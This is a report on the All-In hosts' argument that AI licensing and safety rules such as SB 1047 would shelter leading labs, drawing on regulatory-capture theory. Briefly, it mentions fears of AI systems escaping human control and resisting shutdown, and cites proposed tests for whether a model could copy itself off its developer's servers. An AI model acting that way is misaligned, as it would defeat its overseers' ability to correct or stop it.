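# David Sacks, the All-In podcast and the argument that AI safety rules protect incumbents

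## The podcast, its hosts and the terms of the argument

In 2023 and 2024 the investor David Sacks and his co-hosts on All-In, a podcast about technology, business and politics, argued that rules against an AI catastrophe would mostly protect the companies already in the lead. On this view, having to get a licence to build a powerful model would be a nuisance to OpenAI or Google but might put a startup out of business. The hosts also argued that the warnings behind the rules served a small group of wealthy funders, many of them close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Some of the movement's donors pay for work on AI risk. This report calls the hosts' position the incumbent-protection argument. An incumbent is a firm already established in its market.

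Many investors said similar things in 2023, but this version came to matter in Washington because its best-known proponent took a White House post. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, named Sacks White House AI and crypto czar, and on 23 July 2025 the administration presented its AI Action Plan at an event that the podcast co-hosted. *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) describes a policy launch in the form of a live podcast, with all four hosts on stage and the vice president among the guests. Sacks had produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz. Its 90-odd recommendations include loosening federal and state rules that the administration saw as hindering AI. Sacks said he had never expected to join the government until Trump came on the show.

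### The show

All-In started in March 2020. According to the podcast, the pandemic had stopped four friends from holding their weekly poker game, so they recorded their conversation instead. Jason Calacanis moderates while the other three argue about the week's news, and the hosts often tease one another about their money. Play Podcasts, a listing site, counts 375 episodes by May 2026, with a median length of an hour and 24 minutes. The show is nominally weekly, but 107 of those episodes came out in 2025.

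The best audience figure is from 2025, when one host was already working for the president, so it is a poor guide to how many people heard the argument in 2023. Sayre and Simonetti (2025), in *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too*, give about 750,000 downloads and YouTube views per episode, an estimate by the research firm Podscribe, and place the show among the top 100 podcasts in the United States. The show's standing in the technology business in 2023 is easier to establish. Julia Black, who profiled the hosts for The Information late that year, described a Silicon Valley split about evenly between fans of All-In and people who enjoyed loathing it. An anonymous source familiar with its production told Black that the hosts used it to find deals and to get noticed by the institutions that invest in venture funds. No second source is given for this, but the motive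 would be unsurprising for investors who host a podcast.

The hosts did not give Black an interview. Calacanis had already told Jon Steinberg, an editor at The Information, that they would "let the pod speak for itself". Most of the record of their early argument therefore comes from the show and their social media posts.

### The four hosts

David Sacks was born in Cape Town in 1972 and grew up in Tennessee. He earned an economics degree at Stanford and a law degree at Chicago, then joined the company that became PayPal. He rose to chief operating officer and left when eBay bought the company in 2002. He then founded Yammer, an internal social network for companies, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. His venture firm, Craft Ventures, was founded in 2017 and managed about $3.3 billion by 2023. His personal investments include Uber, SpaceX, Palantir and Airbnb. Sacks has also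 written about politics throughout his career. In 1995 he and Peter Thiel published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on political correctness at Stanford.

Sacks has supported both Republicans and Democrats. He gave $50,000 to Mitt Romney's campaign in 2012, nearly $70,000 to Hillary Clinton's in 2016, and over $1 million to Senate candidates in 2022. In May 2023 he backed Ron DeSantis for president and moderated his campaign launch on Twitter. The next month he held a fundraiser for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. at $10,000 a plate. He publicly turned to Trump in June 2024, with a fundraiser at his San Francisco home that raised about $12 million.

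Chamath Palihapitiya hosted that fundraiser with him. The episode notes on Apple Podcasts for *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg* list a segment of about sixteen minutes in which the two explain why. Palihapitiya, born in Sri Lanka and a Canadian citizen, ran Facebook's growth team before he founded the investment firm Social Capital in 2011. He invested early in Slack and Yammer, and became well known for taking companies public by merging them with listed shell companies. He had donated to Democrats but was moving away from them in 2023. He later co-founded an AI company, 8090.

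Calacanis made his name in New York's dot-com press and sold the blog publisher Weblogs, Inc. to AOL. As an angel investor, he put his own money into Uber and Robinhood when they were just starting. He belongs to Elon Musk's inner circle and advised Musk on buying Twitter, but he had long openly criticized Trump.

The fourth host, David Friedberg, is the most scientifically minded of the hosts. A former Google executive, he founded the Climate Corporation, which sold weather-based products to farmers and was bought by Monsanto for $1.1 billion in 2013. He runs The Production Board, which builds and funds companies in food, agriculture and life sciences. When he discussed politics on the show, he focused more on federal debt than on either party.

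All four men, then, put money into young companies, the very kind of firm the argument set out to defend.

### Regulatory capture and its theorists

The hosts called what they feared regulatory capture, which means that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The idea owes most to the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The phrase "regulatory capture" doesn't appear in Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

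Stigler asked why American oil refiners had persuaded the government to limit imports instead of seeking a cash subsidy. By his figures, the limits cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and a subsidy of half that sum would have pleased the refiners just as much. He reasoned that every new refiner would claim a share of a subsidy until little was left for the old ones, whereas a quota can go to existing firms only. He hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will use the state to control the entry of rivals, and that regulation will often slow the growth of new firms as well.

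Stigler's evidence came mostly from transport. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly the main American routes, had not allowed in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates while the number of licensed carriers kept falling. Stigler thought such a certificate was far more effective at keeping rivals out than anything a firm could do with its own prices. An AI licence would be a similar permit, which helps explain why investors began using the word "capture" so quickly when licensing was discussed.

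He also tried to measure influence. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, and railways wanted the limits low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station and 7,000 if it served two or more, which is to say if it competed with the train. For all 48 states Stigler fitted an equation of the form

weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms) + c × (average rail haul) + d × (share of good roads).

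Farmers wanted heavy trucks, railways objected to them less where rail hauls were long, and good roads could bear them. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler described all three as significant, but for the six-wheel trucks the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. He acknowledged that he had matched rules to interests and left the political process for later. In AI too, evidence that a rule would help OpenAI does not by itself show that OpenAI got it written, or wanted it for that reason.

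Stigler also observed that political bargaining tends to give small firms more than their market share would, which is hard to reconcile with the podcast's version of the argument. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. His theory predicts that firms inside an industry will keep outsiders out. It does not predict that the largest of those firms will benefit most, so that claim needs separate evidence.

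Later economists have qualified the theory. An essay at ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, the first being that he "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) sets out the views of Sam Peltzman, who keeps the main insight in a less absolute form. He argues that a rule can do good on balance and still hurt competition. Large established companies can far more easily afford the high cost of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman's version needs less evidence than Stigler's because it doesn't require anyone to have plotted anything. It is also less useful to an opponent of AI rules, because a drug law that favours Pfizer may still be worth having.

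Neither economist accounts for the campaigners. For that, people in the AI dispute cite Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the late 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome help in getting rid of costly rules, but some were afraid he might succeed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this by pointing out that two very different groups can want the same law, such as a ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because drinkers have to buy from them when bars and shops are shut. Regulators are also content, since the law is easy to administer.

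Yandle thought such alliances do best where there is a real public worry to address. The moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the profit-seekers have money at stake in the law's terms. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "novel but crude" and noted that others had extended it to antitrust law and the North American trade agreement. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in June 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers.

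The Baptists in the story are sincere, and they may be right about drink. A bootlegger's support for a law doesn't show how much harm alcohol does. Similarly, the fact that an AI company would profit from a safety rule doesn't show how dangerous AI is. The incumbent-protection argument needs separate support for each of its claims: that the rules would hurt small developers more than large ones, that the large ones back them for that reason, and that the danger is too slight or remote to justify the burden.

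### What people feared in spring 2023

In the spring of 2023, people who talked about "AI catastrophe" usually meant one of two things. The first was loss of control, in which developers build systems more capable than any human, fail to give them the intended goals, and then cannot correct them or switch them off. The worst outcome would be human extinction. The second was misuse, especially by someone using an AI system to help make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and both fears sounded less like science fiction than they had a year earlier.

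A series of public statements put both in the news. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, a friend of the show, signed it. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable models of the day. In Yandle's terms, the signatories included both Baptists and possible bootleggers.

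Two weeks before that, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong" and proposed a licensing agency. (He had changed his position by a 2025 hearing, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford notes in a passage quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.) All-In released its response three days after the 2023 testimony. According to the timestamps in the episode notes (All-In Podcast, 2023), the hosts spent about 37 minutes on AI, 22 of them under a heading that begins "Regulatory capture angle". The notes also link to a new open-weight model, MPT-7B, and to a ranking of similar models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such a model, so it is hard to see whom a licensing agency would supervise. The hosts usually call these models "open source".

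The hosts called the people giving the warnings "doomers" then and still do. The word is a mostly hostile label for anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Sacks has extended it to people who predict mass unemployment.

### Timeline

- **16 May 2023:** Altman proposes a licensing agency for powerful AI models at a Senate hearing.
- **19 May 2023:** All-In releases episode 129, with its segment on regulatory capture.
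- **June 2024:** Sacks and Palihapitiya host a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco.
- **29 September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill setting safety duties for developers of the largest models.
- **5 December 2024:** Trump names Sacks White House AI and crypto czar.
- **23 July 2025:** The administration presents its AI Action Plan at an event co-hosted by All-In.
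- **3 November 2025:** Sacks, now in office, discusses the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies on a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), a podcast episode.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- **26 March 2026:** Sacks gives up the czar's post and stays on as co-chair of the president's science and technology council.
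- **4 October 2026:** Trump announces an AI task force under Jay Clayton, Sacks's successor as AI adviser.

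## The 2023 argument that AI licensing would protect the leading labs

In his opening statement to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman suggested that the government adopt "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities", including those of his own company (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The requirements would cover both development and release, so a company might need permission to train a model and again to release it.

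When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the three witnesses what rules they would write, Altman went further. He wanted an agency that could license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet its safety standards. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's computers. Independent auditors would check the results. Kennedy then asked whether Altman was qualified to run such an agency. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

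Altman left open where the threshold should lie, and much of the later dispute depends on it. GeekWire (2023) reported that he told the senators oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train large models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying "We don't wanna slow down smaller startups" and "We still need them to comply with things." On 22 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect and audit systems above a capability threshold and restrict their deployment. In the same statement, OpenAI asked governments to exempt companies and open-source projects well below that level from licences and audits.

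The other witnesses' testimony makes it harder to describe the hearing as big companies asking for protection. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a far older and larger company than OpenAI, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her plan, a company using AI in a high-risk setting would assess its effects and tell consumers when they were dealing with a machine. She didn't ask for licences in her opening statement. Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and a persistent critic of the big AI companies, wanted an agency with power to review AI programs before and after release. He also warned the senators that badly designed rules could keep out small companies and achieve little else.

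Altman got a warm reception at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, thanked him for being "very constructive". Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* reported that many analysts took this friendliness as a sign that regulatory capture was likely, but noted that most bills never make it past committee. The free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity attacked the licensing idea that same week in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, calling it "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" and predicting that compliance costs would hurt competition and help China catch up. Sacks was one of several people arguing that week that licensing would protect the leading labs.

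### Sacks's reply

All-In released its answer on 19 May 2023, in episode 129, "Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's 'nuclear' potential, big pharma bundling & more". In All-In Podcast Summary's automated notes, *All-In E129* (2023), Sacks says that Altman "just went straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture". Automated notes can get a word wrong, but the charge is not in doubt, because All-In Podcast used the same phrase in its own chapter list.

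Sacks made the case in conversation and did not lay it out in steps. With help from his later statements and from others who made the same case, it can be reconstructed like this:

1. The company proposing the licence is the one that leads the market.
2. Much of the cost of getting a licence is the same for a small company as for a large one, so it weighs most on the small one.
3. An open-weight model has no single operator whom an agency could license. The agency would have to stop people from publishing capable models, or hold the publisher responsible for what strangers do with them.
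4. Officials do not understand the technology well enough to write the tests, so they will depend on the leading companies for standards and staff.
5. A licence will therefore keep out new competitors and help the leaders hold a position they might otherwise lose.

The conclusion is about what a licence would do, so it doesn't depend on Altman being insincere. Sacks later made the same point about Anthropic, the rival lab that he came to criticize more than OpenAI. According to a transcript from the service Cockatoo, he granted that the company's motives for wanting government permission "may be pure" and "may not be regulatory capture". He still called the result a form of capture because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-watchdog site, dates the remark to the episode of 27 March 2026.

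I think this is a better argument than the one about the end game, but it uses the word "capture" loosely.

Stigler was describing an industry that obtains a rule for its own benefit. Once Sacks grants that the motives may be good, he has to show that the harm to competition exceeds the gain in safety.

The cost premise looks strong when applied to the companies the hosts had in mind. Altman (2023) said in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and testing GPT-4 before release, with help from outside experts. According to Willison (2023), the startup MosaicML trained MPT-7B, the open-weight model linked in the episode notes, from scratch in nine and a half days for $200,000. If an agency had required six months of testing, the testing would have taken about nineteen times as long as the training. A hypothetical $1 million audit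 would have cost five times as much as the model. OpenAI, with a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, could easily have paid for one.

But Altman had proposed to license only models above a threshold, and MPT-7B was far less capable than GPT-4. A company that can spend $100 million on training can probably afford an auditor. An article on Econlib, a free-market economics site, argued that the capital investment already makes entry difficult and that regulation makes it "virtually impossible". But if capital is already the main obstacle, a licence for the most expensive models adds comparatively little.

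Sacks could reasonably reply that Altman's licensing proposal could affect more companies over time. Altman wanted to set the threshold by capability, and the cost of building a model with a given capability tends to fall. A licensing requirement that covers three companies in its first year could cover thirty a few years later under the same law, unless the agency keeps raising the threshold. Cautious officials and companies that already held licences would press the agency not to raise it. This prediction about the threshold's later effects is harder to dismiss than the claim that Altman's proposal would have shut out startups at once.

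On open models, the most telling evidence came from OpenAI, which had published the weights of some early models and then stopped. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, said in March 2023 that sharing such work had been a mistake, because very powerful AI would make it easy to do great harm. But in remarks that Fortune quotes, he also said that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Altman likewise wrote in his testimony that OpenAI offered its most powerful models only as a service "in part to protect its intellectual property". Both men were explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed, not asking Congress to stop other companies from publishing theirs, and Altman had told the senators that he didn't want to slow open-source work down. Still, the remarks show that OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep its models closed, and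 that its leaders knew it.

The hearing also gave some support to the premise about officials. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called Congress's record on new technology humbling and said that the Senate had been created to slow things down. Kennedy asked the head of a company that would be regulated to help write the rules, and then to suggest who might enforce them. An investor watching this might understandably expect the leading labs to end up running their own regulator. But Congress also lacks expertise in aircraft and medicines, and it deals with this by creating agencies that hire specialists. The premise is therefore a stronger argument against a hurried or understaffed agency than against having an agency at all. It also creates a problem for Sacks, because officials who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous cannot tell whether it is safe.

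### Where the hosts differed

Chamath Palihapitiya did not accept Sacks's conclusion. All-In Podcast Summary reports that he supported "thoughtful oversight" and said Silicon Valley was, for the first time in modern history, "more circumspect about a technology than Wall Street". Someone on the show also asked who could do the overseeing. Summify's *E129*, another automated summary, lists a former chief technology officer from the Obama administration as an example of the experience required. Palihapitiya seems to have disagreed with Sacks mostly about the size of the danger. A person can believe everything Sacks said about compliance costs and still want oversight if the technology is risky enough.

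David Friedberg argued on practical grounds that models were becoming smaller and turning up everywhere, and that regulators would find it effectively impossible to track, audit and approve what people ran on their own machines. According to Summify, the hosts compared the task to auditing upgrades to Linux, the free operating system that thousands of people modify and copy. The discussion also covered existing law as an alternative, since prosecutors can already charge someone who uses a model to commit fraud.

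Friedberg was right that a small model can run on a laptop, but Altman's proposal was mainly about data centres. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies own or rent that many. All-In Predictions, a site that uses AI to grade the hosts' forecasts, had not settled this one by November 2025. It noted that regulators were placing duties on the companies that supply models and were not trying to track every device. Such rules can work for new models from known companies, but they do little about a model already in circulation, since nobody can recall the copies.

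There is also some tension between Friedberg's point and Sacks's. If regulators cannot control open models, startups can go on using them, and the licence protects OpenAI from very little. Both points can hold if regulators can control some publishers but not others. MosaicML was a company with an address and investors, and it would have obeyed a law against releasing a capable model without a licence. Startups could have kept the old open models but lost the supply of new ones. A foreign publisher would have had less reason to comply, which leaves a gap in any American licensing scheme and limits how much it could protect American incumbents.

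Jason Calacanis moderated, and the automated summaries of the episode don't attribute a distinct position on licensing to him. They differ on how much the other hosts agreed. Summify reports that they leaned towards the view that regulation was nearly impossible, while All-In Podcast Summary describes "significant disagreements among the hosts". Palihapitiya's support for oversight fits the second description better. In May 2023, at least, the argument that licensing would protect incumbents was Sacks's own position more than a view the hosts shared.

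### Bill Gurley at the All-In Summit

In September 2023, Bill Gurley made a fuller historical case for the argument at the All-In Summit, the podcast's annual conference. Gurley was a longtime partner at the venture firm Benchmark and an early backer of Uber. He started from Stigler's definition of regulatory capture and went through cases from other industries before turning to AI. His talk was called "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, and he closed by crediting Silicon Valley's success to that distance.

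One was Tropos Networks, which made equipment for city-wide Wi-Fi. According to Notescast's *All-In Summit* (2023), Verizon and Comcast opposed a municipal network that would have used its equipment, and the project died. The city was Philadelphia. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2004 that restricted cities from selling broadband, and Fortune reports that similar rules soon spread to other states. This is close to a textbook case of established firms using the state to keep a rival out. But Philadelphia obtained an exemption, and the internet provider EarthLink built much of the network before giving it up in 2008 for lack of customers.

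Gurley also blamed the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Congress meant the law to increase competition, but the largest companies gained market share and venture investment in telecom equipment fell. The law's effect is hard to separate from that of the telecom bubble. Investors had poured money into the industry in the late 1990s, lost a great deal of it when the bubble burst, and would have been wary afterwards under almost any law.

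His health-care example was Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, which benefited from a 2009 law that paid doctors and hospitals to adopt such records. The payments were available only for certified software, and certification favours a company that already has a product and the staff to get it approved. Without that requirement, by Stigler's reasoning, the subsidy would have protected Epic poorly, because new suppliers would have arrived to claim a share. Epic is the closest of Gurley's examples to what Altman had proposed. Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, also mentions Covid antigen tests, which manufacturers could not sell in the United States without federal authorization.

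Gurley then put a New York Times headline about Altman's testimony on the screen. "Sam's just getting started," he said, according to Fortune. "He wants regulation, too." He worried most that the incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source to the government, "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". A company that can download a good model and run it on its own machines has less reason to pay OpenAI for access, and competition from free models limits what OpenAI can charge everyone else.

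He saw open source as a remedy for capture in other industries too. According to TubeGraph, which publishes automated notes on videos, he suggested that shared designs for nuclear fission plants might make them cheaper to build and avoid some of the usual regulatory obstacles. He also hoped that "massive transparency" would expose the influence of money in politics, though he doubted that politicians would fix the problem themselves. The fission example is an awkward one to apply to AI, because many of the people who wanted licences in 2023 compared AI to nuclear technology on the grounds that some designs were too dangerous to share.

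Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, admired Gurley but thought the talk gave founders bad advice. He argued that a startup entering a regulated market cannot succeed by staying away from Washington, because its established competitors are already there. His objection doesn't contradict Gurley's history, but it suggests that small companies can respond to regulatory capture by learning to deal with regulators, as well as by trying to prevent regulation.

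Gurley's cases show that rules can shelter established companies in several ways, some of them unintended. But he chose these cases because they went badly. A fair test would include rules that large companies wanted but that didn't harm competition, and rules that they fought but that harmed it anyway.

### Autumn 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, giving the hosts an actual policy to argue about. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but it did not require them to obtain a licence.

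The hosts spent about 21 minutes on the order in All-In's *E152*, "Real estate chaos, WeWork bankruptcy, Biden regulates AI, Ukraine's 'Cronkite Moment' & more", dated 3 November 2023. The segment's chapter heading includes "end game" and "regulatory capture", the terms Sacks had used in May. According to Summify's automated summary, speakers on the show said the order was too broad and confusing, regulated methods instead of outcomes, and might put the United States at a disadvantage. The complaint about methods resembles IBM's argument to the Senate that the government should concern itself with what people do with AI, not with how engineers build it.

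Some of these objections were better than others. The order was long and gave instructions to many agencies, so a small company could reasonably have wondered which parts would affect it. Counting operations is also a crude way to measure danger, because it measures how much computation went into a model rather than what the model can do. But according to the summary, critics also complained that the safety reviews relied on voluntary compliance, and a rule that companies are free to ignore is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

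The reporting threshold was also very high. A standard rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For MPT-7B, with about 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, this comes to roughly 4 × 10^22. The order's threshold was about 2,400 times higher. At the price Mosaic paid, a training run of that size would have cost around $480 million. The startups that the hosts were defending did not train models on anything like that scale, so the order could hurt them only if a later government lowered the threshold or turned the reports into permits. The hosts' case against the order was mostly a case about where it might lead.

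Prominent researchers were making a similar charge by then. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would amount to regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Their expertise gave the charge more weight among engineers than it would have had coming from a venture capitalist. But both had interests of their own, since Meta was giving away its Llama models and stood to lose from limits on open release, and Ng ran a fund that built AI startups. LeCun and Ng also claimed that the danger itself was greatly exaggerated, which Sacks's argument does not require.

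On 17 November, two weeks after the episode on Biden's order, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. In his Senate testimony, Altman had described that board as a safeguard, telling senators that a nonprofit controlled the company, that its independent directors held no equity, and that its "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board.

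The crisis matters to the incumbent-protection argument because it gave people a reason to doubt Altman's assurances about OpenAI's unusual structure. The directors lost to the company's staff and its largest investor as soon as they used their power. But the crisis also showed that people within OpenAI had different motives. Some of the directors who removed Altman had ties to AI safety and effective altruism, and they acted against the company's commercial interests. In Yandle's terms, the board had included both Baptists and bootleggers, who wanted different things.

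### Later positions

Altman appeared on the show in May 2024, and by then the hosts' attention was moving to California. Their general views on regulation changed less than the politics around them. According to Shortform's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, by June 2026 the hosts were discussing how warnings about AI risk had helped large companies capture regulation, and were recommending industry self-regulation instead. If that is a fair account of all four, Palihapitiya had moved some way from the oversight he favoured in 2023. StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, a machine-made guide to a July 2026 episode, describes him discussing businesses that were adopting open models and the falling value of having the best model. He could have made these observations about the market while still wanting some government oversight.

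Friedberg stayed close to his original position. In the July episode he compared open models with earlier open-source software and discussed China's interest in making AI a cheap commodity. In 2023 he had argued that open models would spread too widely for regulators to follow, and their spread since then has strengthened that argument. Calacanis argued as an investor that competition from open models could damage the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI when they went public. If he is right, the leading labs have more to gain from restrictions on open models than they did in 2023, though this doesn't mean they have asked for them.

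Sacks also applied his argument to self-regulation backed by official powers. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) summarizes an August episode in which he attacked proposals for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supported the idea. Sacks said this body would in practice be a government agency whose approval companies would need before releasing a model, and that it would protect incumbents from competition. Much as he had in episode 129, he objected to any requirement for permission, whoever granted it.

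Altman's position changed much more. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he warned against letting ill-considered rules slow American AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders. In July 2026, Altman proposed in the Financial Times a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

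These reversals are hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI wanted licences purely to keep out rivals. The company faced more competition in 2025 than in 2023, much of it from cheap open models, so licensing would have been more valuable to it just when Altman stopped asking for it. A defender of Sacks could answer that Altman stopped because he saw that the new administration would never agree. That may well be true, but a sincere supporter of licensing could have gone quiet for the same reason.

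## The hosts' objections to California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which set safety duties for developers of the largest AI models. Until then the hosts had mostly argued about what regulators might do. Altman had only suggested a licence, and Biden's order required little more than reports from companies. The bill included penalties, and both houses of the legislature passed it before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

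The hosts put their objections to Altman when he came on the show that May. Some of these were fair to the bill as it then stood. But their most serious charge was that developers would need the government's approval before releasing a model, which the bill did not require.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The first figure matched the threshold in Biden's order. A model had to exceed both, and the two tests coincide at a price of

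$100 million ÷ 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations.

While computing costs more than $1 per 10^18 operations, any model that passes 10^26 operations has also cost over $100 million, so only the number of operations determines whether the bill applies. Below that price, the $100 million threshold determines it instead. MosaicML paid nearly $5 per 10^18 operations for MPT-7B in 2023. If the price fell to 50 cents, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

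The best argument against Altman's licence was that a threshold could cover more and more companies as capable models became cheaper to build. Under SB 1047, a California agency would have updated the number of operations every year from 2027, and could have lowered it. But the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, apart from inflation, so only the legislature, not the agency, could have extended the bill to new models that cost less.

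The bill had a separate test for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. At $1 per 10^18 operations, that much computation would cost $30 million.

The bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Harm on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision also counted if that conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

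Most of the duties took effect before training began. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down quickly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for danger, including danger from later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of carrying it out and publish a copy with trade secrets and hazardous information removed, though the attorney general could ask for the full version.

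The bill required a developer to assess, before release, whether a model could cause a critical harm or materially help someone else to cause one, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained, but left that judgement to the developer. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance and file it with the attorney general within 30 days after the release, and every year after that. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor annually. It had to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

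The bill also required companies that ran very large computing clusters to check any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model. The penalty for a first violation was at most $50,000.

The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of what a developer had spent on computation to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A company that had spent $100 million on that computation would have risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court to order a company to stop.

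Some lesser-known provisions would have helped small companies. The bill would have barred developers from using their terms of service to shift their liability under the act onto customers, including startups that built products on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and had no power to negotiate. It also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to widen access to computing power, but only if the legislature later funded it.

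### How the drafts changed

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the California Legislature's list of versions. Altman's interview took place between the fourth and fifth amendments, when the bill was stricter than the final text in several ways.

They gave a larger role to a new state office. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March version already set up a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. In the California Legislature's draft of 5 June, this was the Frontier Model Division, which would receive a yearly certification from each developer under penalty of perjury. That draft also required developers to implement the division's guidance and "industry best practices", including the safety practices of companies with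 comparable models. A new competitor might have had a legal duty to copy OpenAI's procedures. Sacks had warned in general terms that officials would rely on the leading companies for their standards, and this clause came close to requiring that.

The early drafts also let a developer avoid most of the duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". When the bill first passed the Senate on 21 May, a developer qualified if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. That is hard to show for a model that does not exist yet. In June the standard became "reasonable assurance", which under the draft did not mean certainty.

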